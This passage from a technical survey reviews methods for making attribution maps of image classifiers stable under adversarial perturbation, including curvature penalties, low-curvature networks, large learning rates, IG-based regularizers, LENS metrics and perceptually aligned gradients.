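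Computing the whole Hessian H takes one backward pass per input value, or 150,528 passes for a 224 by 224 color image. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its Frobenius norm instead. They draw a random vector v with independent standard normal entries and compute v·∇g, where g is the class score. The derivative of this single number with respect to the input is Hv. The average of ‖Hv‖² over many draws approximates ‖H‖_F². Each draw takes two backward passes, but training also requires differentiating the result with respect to the weights.

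Another estimate, used in the CURE method, replaces Hv with a finite difference, (∇f(x + hv) − ∇f(x))/h for a small step h. This avoids second derivatives with respect to the input, but it needs gradients at two points, and training must still differentiate through them. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, timed CURE at about 500 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 100 for standard training.

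The Frobenius norm measures how much the gradient changes under random noise, averaged over all directions. An attacker needs only the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures the change in that direction. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalize this eigenvalue. In the ReLU networks they study, the second derivatives of the class scores are zero away from the creases, so a penalty on them would have no effect. The loss is still curved, because softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, is smooth. Away from the creases, the Hessian of the loss is

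H = J (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Jᵀ

where p is the vector of class probabilities and the columns of J are the gradients of the class scores. With two classes, this matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, p₁p₂‖∇z₁ − ∇z₂‖², where z₁ and z₂ are the scores. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the gradients or by making the predictions more confident. The creases, which caused all the instability in the example of the maximum, don't appear in the formula, so only experiments can show whether the penalty helps.

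Wang and colleagues tested the penalty with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked the maps of 500 images with the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues and the targeted attack from 2019. On nearly every measure, the penalty made all the attribution methods more stable than ordinary training did. It did about as well as adversarial training and sometimes better. IG-NORM, the method of Chen and colleagues that penalizes changes in the IG map, gave the most stable maps. But training with it was slow, reduced accuracy, and depended so much on the initial weights that Wang and colleagues reported the best of several attempts.

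They also found that on an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier, a perturbation computed only to disrupt the gradient map disrupted the IG map too. A change to the network can therefore protect several explanation methods at once.

### Limiting curvature at every input

Penalizing curvature on the training images may not lower it elsewhere. Srinivas and colleagues found that in an ordinarily trained network, the average Hessian norm was more than ten times as large on test images as on training images.

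The alternative is to limit curvature at all inputs through the weights and activation functions. For fully connected networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved an upper limit on the Hessian that depends only on the size of each weight matrix and the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. For softplus these derivatives are at most 1 and β/4. This suggests training with softplus at a small β and using weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Both add little computation.

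They tried both, along with the Hessian penalty, on CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies of up to 88%. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. The modified networks' maps changed less than an ordinary network's, and combining all three methods worked best. But random noise is an easier test than an attack.

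Srinivas and colleagues developed the layer-based approach further. They start from a different measure, normalized curvature:

C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

Here the norm of the Hessian is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Normalized curvature measures the relative change in the gradient, which stays the same when the function is doubled, even though the Hessian doubles. If the input moves by d, the gradient changes by roughly a fraction ‖d‖·C of its length.

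The chain rule shows how the layers contribute. For a function of one input made of two layers, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)),

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′) · f₁′

Each layer adds its own normalized curvature, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. A similar limit holds for a full network, with an extra factor nᵢ for the width of layer i:

C_f ≤ Σᵢ nᵢ · max C_fᵢ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ₌₁…ᵢ₋₁₎ max ‖∇fⱼ‖

The right-hand side depends only on the layers and applies to every input. Training can lower it without computing any second derivatives. Linear layers have no curvature, so it's enough to control the curvature of the activation functions and the slopes of the linear layers.

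The normalized curvature of softplus is at most β, but a small β causes a problem. At an input of 0, softplus outputs (log 2)/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks, and a stack of n softplus functions outputs log(n + 1)/β. Srinivas and colleagues subtract the offset to get centered softplus,

s₀(t) = (1/β) · log((1 + exp(βt))/2)

which is always 0 at t = 0. It approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line t/2 as β shrinks to zero. Each activation layer learns its own β during training, and a penalty on β pushes the layer toward a straight line unless the task needs a sharper bend.

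The method divides each linear layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no linear layer can lengthen a vector. Batch normalization layers can also lengthen vectors, because they divide each channel by its typical spread. Forcing their maximum stretch down to 1 made training diverge or fail, so each of these layers instead learns a cap γ on its stretch. The penalty is a weighted sum of all the β and log γ values. It is easier to train with than the bound itself, whose products grow exponentially with depth.

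The table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The gradient penalty adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss.

| Training method | Accuracy | Normalized curvature | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 270.9 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 77.4% | 70.4 | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.3% | 69.5 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 89.5 | 270 |
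| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 25.3 | 350 |
| CURE | 76.5% | 116.3 | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 63.8 | 500 |

Lowering curvature reduced accuracy very little here. But softplus with weight decay, the method from 2020, lowered curvature as much as the new architecture, with no extra training time. Combining the new architecture with the gradient penalty gave the lowest curvature. Srinivas and colleagues did not try the gradient penalty with softplus and weight decay, so it is unclear how much of that result is due to the architecture.

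The method's parts also overlap in their effects. Centered softplus alone reduced normalized curvature to 57.5, and capping batch normalization alone reduced it to 65.8. Rescaling the weight matrices, which takes the most computation, did not lower it when used alone. Srinivas and colleagues still recommend controlling every part, because in other architectures one layer could compensate for limits on another.

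To test gradient stability, they added random noise with lengths from 0.001 to 0.1 and measured the relative change in the gradient. The change was about ten times smaller for the combined method than for standard training, close to the ratio of the two curvatures (270.9 to 25.3). This noise is very weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of length 0.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image changes each value by less than half a brightness step.

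Low curvature alone barely protects the predictions. It keeps explanations stable because the gradient changes little between nearby inputs, but if the gradient is steep, a small perturbation can still change the prediction. Perturbations of length 0.1, chosen to cause errors, cut accuracy to 37.6% for the standard network and 39.7% for the low-curvature network. With the gradient penalty added, the low-curvature network's accuracy was 63.4%, close to the 64.7% from adversarial training.

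### Raising the learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues lower curvature by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, almost to the point where training diverges. Their method, which they call implicit curvature regularization, needs no penalty or new architecture.

To see why the learning rate matters, suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is ½aw², where a is the curvature of the loss with respect to w. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηa)w, which shrinks in magnitude only if a is below 2/η. Training with a larger η can therefore settle only where the loss is flatter. A similar limit of 2/η holds for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches, near a stable minimum of a squared loss.

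This limit concerns changes to the weights, while explanations depend on changes to the input. The first layer connects the two because it multiplies the input x by a weight matrix θ. A small change to x has the same effect on the rest of the network as some change to θ, and the chain rule gives

‖∇ₓz‖ ≤ (‖θ‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_θ z‖

for any output z. If the output responds weakly to changes in the weights, it also responds weakly to changes in the input. By the formula J(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jᵀ, small input gradients in turn keep the input curvature of the loss low. Combining these steps limits input curvature to about 2/(ηc), where c adds up a ratio like ‖x‖²/‖θ‖² for every layer.

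Proposition 1 states the conclusion: of two networks trained with different constant learning rates, the one with the larger rate has, on average, an input Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is no higher. It makes three assumptions:

- Training is close to convergence and in a stable regime.
- The loss is twice continuously differentiable with respect to both weights and inputs. ReLU networks violate this at their creases.
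- The quantity c does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that a larger learning rate lowers the upper bound on curvature, but a network trained with a smaller rate might have curvature far below its own, higher bound. The proof's claim that the distance to the bound shrinks as the learning rate rises makes this more of a concern, because it implies that networks trained with smaller rates are further below their bounds. The proposition gives a reason to expect the effect, but the evidence for it comes from experiments.

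In their main experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured sensitivity by attacking the gradient map of the log-probability on 500 images. They scaled the original and attacked maps to length 1, took the distance between them, and subtracted a small amount for any change in the output. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

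The comparison includes sharpness-aware minimization, which at each step shifts the weights to raise the loss, then updates them to lower the loss at the shifted point. Mehrpanah and colleagues call one method explicit curvature regularization, but it penalizes the input gradient, so the table lists it as a gradient penalty.

| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | Training cost |
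|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Standard |
| Smooth activations | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Standard |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times the time |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | Twice the passes |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | Twice the passes |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Standard |

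Training with the large learning rate matched the stability of the gradient penalty in about a quarter of the training time, and accuracy was only one point lower. It also cut the sensitivity of IG on ResNet-50 from 0.10 to 0.05. Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested beta-smoothing after training. It reduced sensitivity on ResNet-50 to 0.00, but the softplus network that produced those maps had an accuracy of 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

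Several choices in the setup favor the large learning rate. The standard ResNet-50 was trained with a rate of 0.005, compared with 0.5 for the large rate and an initial rate of 0.1 for the ResNet that Srinivas and colleagues trained, so a network trained in the usual way may already have part of the benefit of a large rate.

The standard transformer used ReLU, although vision transformers normally use GELU, a smooth activation. The "smooth activations" row for ViT-B/16 is the GELU version, which reached the same sensitivity of 0.07 without a large learning rate, but with lower accuracy. The transformer also needed a learning rate ten times smaller for its final classification layer, because a single large rate made training unstable.

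Adversarial training used perturbations of at most 0.0001 on ResNet-50 and 0.001 on the transformer, while the attack on the maps had a radius of 1. The table therefore shows little about how adversarial training performs at its usual strength. The attack took only 10 steps, compared with 300 for Ghorbani and colleagues.

Results on smaller images were mixed. On CIFAR-10, a large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of an 18-layer ResNet from 0.35 to 0.24. Adversarial training reached 0.18 and smooth activations reached 0.08, but the gradient penalty made the maps less stable. On STL-10, which has few labeled images, a large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a small transformer only from 0.69 to 0.65.

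### Why attention maps respond differently

The stability of attention-based attributions depends on how concentrated the attention can become. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this concentration with entropy, which is highest when every position receives equal weight. Softmax makes the weights at each position positive and scales them to sum to 1.

If an attention map has two positions and each attention weight must stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the two most different maps are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), which are 0.28 apart. If the weights can range from 0.01 to 0.99, the largest distance is 1.39. Large learning rates produce larger weight matrices in the attention layers, which widen the gaps between the scores that enter softmax and let attention become more concentrated. Training that steadies the gradient can therefore leave more room for an attacker to move the attention map. As with Proposition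 1, the largest distance is an upper limit and doesn't show that an attacker can reach it.

To test whether the scaling is responsible, they replaced softmax with kernel attention. Kernel attention applies an activation function to the two sets of vectors that attention compares and multiplies the results, without making the weights sum to 1. The table gives the sensitivity of five attention-based maps on Imagenette. Rollout and flow are two ways of tracing attention back through all the layers.

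| Map | Softmax, standard rate | Softmax, large rate | Kernel, standard rate | Kernel, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax attention, the large learning rate improved none of the maps and made rollout almost three times as sensitive. With kernel attention, it improved three of the five maps but made those that combine attention with gradients less stable. Every map except flow was less stable with kernel attention and a large learning rate than with ordinary softmax attention.

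The improvement appeared only when the kernel used GELU. With ReLU, softplus and two other functions, as with softmax, more concentrated attention was associated with higher sensitivity. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that removing the scaling is necessary but not sufficient, and they do not explain why GELU differs from similar functions.

Even the claim that it is necessary has an exception in their own data. On CIFAR-10, a large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the last-layer softmax map from 0.91 to 0.00. But attention in that network was almost perfectly even across positions, so its maps contained little information.

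## How can training penalize changes in the explanation directly?

Curvature training makes maps stable by limiting how fast the gradient changes. A more direct approach computes the explanation during training and adds a penalty when a small perturbation can change it. Chen and colleagues proposed the first defense of this kind, Robust Attribution Regularization, in 2019. Later methods keep its structure and change what the penalty measures.

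### Two objectives built on Integrated Gradients

For a training image x with loss ℓ(x), the general objective is

ℓ(x) + λ · max s(IG(x, x′))

The maximum runs over all images x′ that differ from x by at most ε at every pixel. The function s turns the IG scores into a single number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here IG uses the training image as its baseline instead of the usual black image, and it explains the loss instead of the usual class score. Each entry of IG(x, x′) is therefore one pixel's contribution to the change in loss from x to x′.

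Chen and colleagues tested two versions. IG-NORM uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the scores:

ℓ(x) + λ · max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

IG-SUM-NORM adds the plain sum to the norm, which gives

max [ℓ(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁]

The second formula follows from completeness, the property that IG scores sum to the change in the output. Suppose s is only the plain sum and λ is 1. The penalty is then the largest possible value of ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), and the objective becomes

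ℓ(x) + max [ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)] = max ℓ(x′)

Adversarial training minimizes exactly this worst-case loss, so it is a weak form of attribution regularization. It is weak because scores of opposite sign cancel in a sum. If a perturbation raises the loss by 3 through one pixel and lowers it by 3 through another, the sum is 0 and adversarial training penalizes neither score. The L1 norm of the same scores is 6, so a penalty on the norm would still apply.

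Chen and colleagues prove that for one-layer networks, with common loss functions and λ = 1, the L1 penalty gives the same objective as adversarial training. In these networks, the worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so all the scores are positive and none cancel.

### The training loop

Each update of the weights has an attack stage and a learning stage.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the training image x.
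2. Estimate IG between x and the current point, and compute how the quantity inside the maximum depends on each pixel. Move every pixel one small step in the direction that raises this quantity, then clip the result to stay within ε.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times, from 7 for color photographs to 40 for MNIST digits. Call the result x*.
4. Hold x* fixed, estimate IG again with a finer sum of 50 points, and update the weights to lower the objective.

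IG is computed from gradients, so steps 2 and 4 both need second derivatives. The attack takes most of the time. On MNIST, it runs for 40 steps and estimates IG with 10 points at each one, which takes about 400 gradient computations per image before each weight update.

### What the penalty measures

*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) treats IG(x, x′) as the difference between the ordinary IG maps of the two images. This equality holds if the path from the black image to x′ passes through x, but not for the straight paths used in practice.

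The change in an IG map can be much larger than the norm of IG between the two inputs. If the loss is the maximum of two inputs, moving from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) changes the IG map with a baseline of (0, 0) from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00), a total change of 2. But IG between the two points is only (−0.005, 0.005), with an L1 norm of 0.01. If the loss is x₁ instead, the map hardly changes, from (1.00, 0) to (0.99, 0), yet the norm is again 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the worst-case penalty is also the same for both functions, so IG-NORM does not favor the one with the stable map.

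For small ε, the penalty is approximately ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient. Chen and colleagues show that estimating IG with a single point gives exactly this gradient penalty. IG-NORM therefore works largely by making the loss less sensitive to the pixels. Smaller gradients also lower the curvature away from the creases, by the earlier formula for the Hessian of the loss.

### Results against standard and adversarial training

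Chen and colleagues used four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small gray images of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). With pixel values from 0 to 1, the bound ε was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the color images in GTSRB and Flower. They attacked the ordinary IG maps of correctly classified test images with the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. Each cell gives the top-k intersection, with k = 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets, followed by Kendall's correlation.

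| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47% / 0.18 | 63% / 0.24 | 71% / 0.28 | 72% / 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39% / 0.46 | 46% / 0.63 | 59% / 0.62 | 72% / 0.67 |
| GTSRB | 54% / 0.68 | 69% / 0.75 | 75% / 0.76 | 74% / 0.77 |
| Flower | 8% / 0.50 | 56% / 0.78 | 65% / 0.76 | 66% / 0.80 |

The next table gives the accuracy of the same networks, first on unchanged images and then on images perturbed to cause errors.

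| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% / 0% | 98% / 92% | 99% / 81% | 98% / 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91% / 0% | 86% / 73% | 85% / 66% | 85% / 70% |
| GTSRB | 99% / 21% | 98% / 83% | 97% / 75% | 96% / 77% |
| Flower | 87% / 0% | 84% / 42% | 85% / 24% | 82% / 47% |

IG-SUM-NORM gave more stable maps than adversarial training on all four datasets, by both measures. IG-NORM also had higher top-k intersection on all four, but its Kendall correlation was slightly lower on Fashion-MNIST and Flower. The benefit of adding the norm varies widely. On Flower, IG-SUM-NORM raised top-k intersection by 58 points, and adversarial training alone raised it by 48. On Fashion-MNIST, the gains were 33 and 7 points, respectively. When Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with plain gradient maps, adversarial training was ahead on Fashion-MNIST, with a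 top-k intersection of 58% against 55%.

Some of these margins may be noise. The Flower test set has only 136 images. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM ten times, varying only the number of points in the IG sum of step 4. More points make the sum more accurate, which should help if accuracy matters, but the top-k intersection varied between 60% and 71% with no clear trend. They chose 50 points because that run had the most stable maps. The run with the most points, 100, scored below adversarial training on both measures.

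Training also failed to minimize the penalty. On MNIST, the ordinary loss ended near 1 while the IG norm stayed between 10 and 20. In deeper networks, gradient descent became very unstable. Chen and colleagues link this instability to the second derivatives.

### Making the gradient resemble the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, avoid comparing two explanations. Their method, ART, compares each gradient with its own image. Let g(x) be the gradient of the true class's score. The triangle inequality gives

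‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖δ‖

If the gradient stays close to the image everywhere near x, two similar images there must have similar gradients. ART measures closeness by the angle between gradient and image. If each gradient lies within 20 degrees of its image, the angle between the two gradients is at most 40 degrees plus the small angle between the images.

The penalty is

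log(1 + exp(d(g_true, x) − d(g_wrong, x)))

where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity and g_wrong is the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong class. Lowering it pulls the true class's gradient toward the image and pushes the wrong class's gradient away. At each update, a three-step attack looks for the nearby image with the highest penalty, and the network then trains on that image with both the ordinary loss and the penalty. Singh and colleagues compute the penalty with softplus in place of ReLU, because ReLU's second derivatives vanish.

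Alignment is sufficient but not necessary for stability. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient map is perfectly stable, but the penalty would still apply because that gradient need not resemble any image. Sarkar and colleagues also point out that, because black pixels have a value of 0, the penalty moves attribution from an object to its background when the object is darker.

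The table uses the same format as before to show how stable IG maps are for larger networks than Chen and colleagues used. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% / 0.49 | 69% / 0.72 | 93% / 0.92 |
| SVHN | 60% / 0.57 | 40% / 0.56 | 61% / 0.73 |
| GTSRB | 69% / 0.76 | 86% / 0.88 | 92% / 0.89 |
| Flower | 38% / 0.56 | 81% / 0.84 | 80% / 0.85 |

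ART did much better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but only equally well on Flower. On SVHN, adversarial training lowered the top-k intersection by 21 points, so it does not always improve explanations. ART was more accurate than adversarial training on unchanged images in all four datasets (90% against 87% on CIFAR-10), but its predictions were easier to attack. It classified 33% of perturbed Flower images correctly, compared with 70% for adversarial training.

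ART was also more robust to attacks designed to make an image's map look like another image's. On CIFAR-10, the maps kept 71% of their top pixels under these attacks with ART, compared with 32% with adversarial training.

Singh and colleagues list results for IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM beside these, but they took those figures from Chen and colleagues, who used a smaller network. On Flower, standard training kept 8% of the top pixels with the small network and 38% with the large one, so the choice of network accounts for part of ART's apparent lead over the two IG objectives.

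### Shaping the map and weighting its changes

Sarkar and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues consider only the true class and penalize changes of the same size equally at every pixel. Sarkar and colleagues add two penalties to the loss on a perturbed image.

One shapes the maps without comparing them. It converts the IG scores for a class into a probability distribution over pixels, P, and measures its distance from the uniform distribution U by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

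KL(U‖P_wrong) − KL(U‖P_true)

Minimizing this spreads the map of the strongest wrong class evenly over the image and concentrates the true class's map on a few pixels.

The other penalty depends on each pixel's original score a and its change Δa under the perturbation. If the change moves the score toward zero, the penalty is |Δa|. If the change moves it away from zero, the penalty is only |a · Δa|. For a pixel that scores 0.5, a fall of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1 and a rise of 0.1 adds 0.05. This weighting protects important pixels, but it lets unimportant ones rise with little penalty. A pixel that rises from 0.01 to 0.51 adds only 0.005, yet it overtakes the one at 0.5. The weighting still helped slightly in practice, since removing it lowered the top-k intersection by one or two points on the three datasets tested.

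On the same small networks that Chen and colleagues used, the two penalties together scored higher than IG-SUM-NORM on all four datasets. Training took at most 20% to 25% longer.

| Dataset | IG-SUM-NORM | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72% / 0.31 | 81% / 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72% / 0.67 | 82% / 0.72 |
| GTSRB | 74% / 0.77 | 77% / 0.79 |
| Flower | 66% / 0.80 | 70% / 0.81 |

Sarkar and colleagues describe these scores as medians, but Chen and colleagues describe the same IG-SUM-NORM figures as averages. If both descriptions are right, part of the lead comes from comparing different statistics. Either penalty alone gave about half to three-quarters of the improvement in top-k intersection on Flower, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

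On the larger network that Singh and colleagues used, the new penalties raised the top-k intersection on Flower to 96%, compared with 80% for ART, and accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. On GTSRB, the two methods tied at 92%, but the new penalties gave a higher Kendall's correlation (0.95 against 0.89).

### Comparing whole maps

A later objective, IGR, compares the complete IG maps of the original and perturbed images. Wang and Kong, who linked cosine similarity to Kendall's correlation, used that link to design it. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) gives the formula as

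ℓ(x′) + β · KL(f(x)‖f(x′)) + λ · (1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x′)))

The first term is the loss on the perturbed image, the second keeps the two predictions close, and the third penalizes the angle between the two maps. In the example of the maximum, the third term captures what IG-NORM missed, because the maps (1.00, 0) and (0, 1.00) are perpendicular and the penalty is therefore 1. For the function x₁, the penalty is 0. Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor does not lower the penalty.

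The most recent objective in this family comes from *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which trains a network so that its attributions follow geometric transformations of the image, a property called equivariance. Unlike the earlier penalties, this one requires the attribution map to change in a predictable way. If the image rotates, the map should rotate with it. The training signal comes from comparing the maps of the original and transformed images, so it needs no extra labels.

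### Do the rank measures exaggerate fragility?

All the scores so far compare maps pixel by pixel. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes explanations look more fragile than they are. If every highlighted pixel shifts by one position, the map still marks the same petal, but the top-k intersection can fall close to zero. They found that random noise can look as damaging as a deliberate attack when measured by top-k intersection.

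Their alternative, LENS, counts two top-ranked pixels as a match if they are close together. Let S be the set of top k pixels before the attack and T the set afterwards. Around each pixel, LENS draws a square window that extends w pixels in every direction. LENS-precision is the share of S that falls inside the windows around T, and LENS-recall is the share of T that falls inside the windows around S. With w = 0, both equal the top-k intersection. For rank correlations, LENS first replaces each score with the average over its window. This averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so the curvature limits on gradient maps still apply.

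A second change is to spread out the pixels that count. In many maps, the top 1,000 pixels crowd into one small region, even when the image has several important parts. Kamath and colleagues pick the highest-scoring pixel, exclude its neighbors, pick the highest remaining pixel, and continue until they have k "diverse" pixels. They argue that crowding makes a map easier to attack. Sarkar and colleagues assume the opposite, since their first penalty is designed to concentrate the true class's map.

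The new measures give much higher scores. For one attacked flower photograph, the top-k intersection was 0.14, while LENS-recall with w = 2 was 0.40, and 0.95 with diverse pixels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the average score rose from about 40% to more than 90% with LENS-precision and a window of only 3 by 3 pixels.

But wide windows also raise the scores of unrelated maps. Chen and colleagues' flower photographs are 128 by 128 pixels. If the top 1,000 pixels of two maps were each scattered at random over such an image, 6% would coincide on average. About 43% would fall within a 3 by 3 window around a top pixel in the other map, and about 79% within a 5 by 5 window. Real top pixels cluster, which changes these rates, but diverse pixels are spread out by design. This chance overlap makes the score of 0.95 less impressive than it looks.

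The high scores also come from tests with attacks designed to lower other measures. When Kamath and colleagues attacked LENS-precision directly, their attack lowered it less than the original attack did. They conclude that attacking a measure that tolerates local shifts may need different ideas. Until someone finds a stronger attack, LENS scores could overstate worst-case robustness.

Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, showing them the maps of a flower photograph before and after a perturbation without saying which was which. They counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with LENS and 30% as agreeing with top-k intersection. However, an answer counted for top-k only if the person preferred the original map. Preferring the perturbed map counted for LENS, as did answering that the maps looked different but both related to the image. Someone choosing at random between two clearly different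 maps would therefore support LENS half the time.

On the small datasets that Chen and colleagues used, adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM gave more stable IG maps than standard training under both the old and new measures. On ImageNet, however, the ranking depends on the measure. The table compares a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under random noise, with w = 3 for LENS-recall. LRP and DeepLIFT pass scores backward through the layers by their own rules, and GradSHAP averages gradients over several baselines.

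| Attribution | Top-k, standard | Top-k, adversarial | LENS-recall, standard | LENS-recall, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Image × gradient | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GradSHAP | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| IG | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Standard training gave the more stable maps for four of the six methods when measured by top-k intersection. Adversarial training was ahead for four of the six when measured by LENS-recall, though the gap for IG was only 0.02. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. The comparison used random noise, so it does not establish which network would better withstand an attacker.

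Whether a local shift is harmless depends on what the map is for. A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy needs the right region, so a shift of one pixel makes no difference. In a loan application, income and age may be in adjacent columns, but moving the attribution from one to the other changes the explanation completely.

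## Why do adversarially trained models have gradients that people can read?

Adversarial training has no penalty on explanations, but in most comparisons so far it made attribution maps more stable than standard training did. It also gives image classifiers input gradients that trace the object, whereas the gradients of standard classifiers look like noise. Researchers call these readable gradients perceptually aligned. They are an unintended effect of adversarial training, and there are several competing explanations for them.

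### The min-max objective

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal of adversarial training as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss on an image x with label y, and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the same worst-case loss that Chen and colleagues derived from IG. Δ is usually defined by either an L∞ bound, which lets every pixel change by up to ε, or an L2 bound, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

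Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD follows the same steps as IG-NORM's attack stage, but it raises the loss itself, so it needs no IG scores. Training then updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. Each update takes several extra passes through the network, and the method may need more training data.

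### What the gradients look like

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into a few broad groups. They processed the gradients only by clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest for display. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of the standard networks had no coherent pattern.

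They also followed the gradient much further than any perturbation used in training. On the ImageNet groups, they trained one network against L2 perturbations of length 1, then attacked images with perturbations of length 40. The attacked images looked like members of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but like noisy copies of the originals when it was a standard network. Later studies often use this second test, since a gradient that turns a dog into a recognizable cat must contain information about what cats look like. Both tests depend on a person's judgment.

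### Readable gradients without strong robustness

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing also produces gradients people can read, although it doesn't search for worst-case perturbations. Randomized smoothing averages the classifier's output over Gaussian noise added to the input, and SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of this same average. Unlike SmoothGrad, randomized smoothing also uses the average to make predictions and trains the network on noisy images.

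Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with noise of σ = 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1. They estimated each gradient by averaging over 20 noisy copies of an image, then changed the image along that gradient toward a chosen class. The resulting images resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. A larger σ tended to produce a single object, and a smaller one produced scattered parts. SmoothGrad maps of ordinary networks also look cleaner than plain gradients, so part of the effect may come from the averaging rather than the training.

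Readable gradients also appear in networks that are not very robust. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with four L∞ bounds. The table gives each version's accuracy on unchanged images and under 10-step PGD attacks of two sizes.

| Training bound | Unchanged images | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
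|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Even the network trained with a bound of 1/255 had gradients that lined up with the image, and it was as accurate on unchanged images as a network with standard training. But it got almost every image wrong under the stronger attack, so a readable gradient is poor evidence that a network's predictions are robust.

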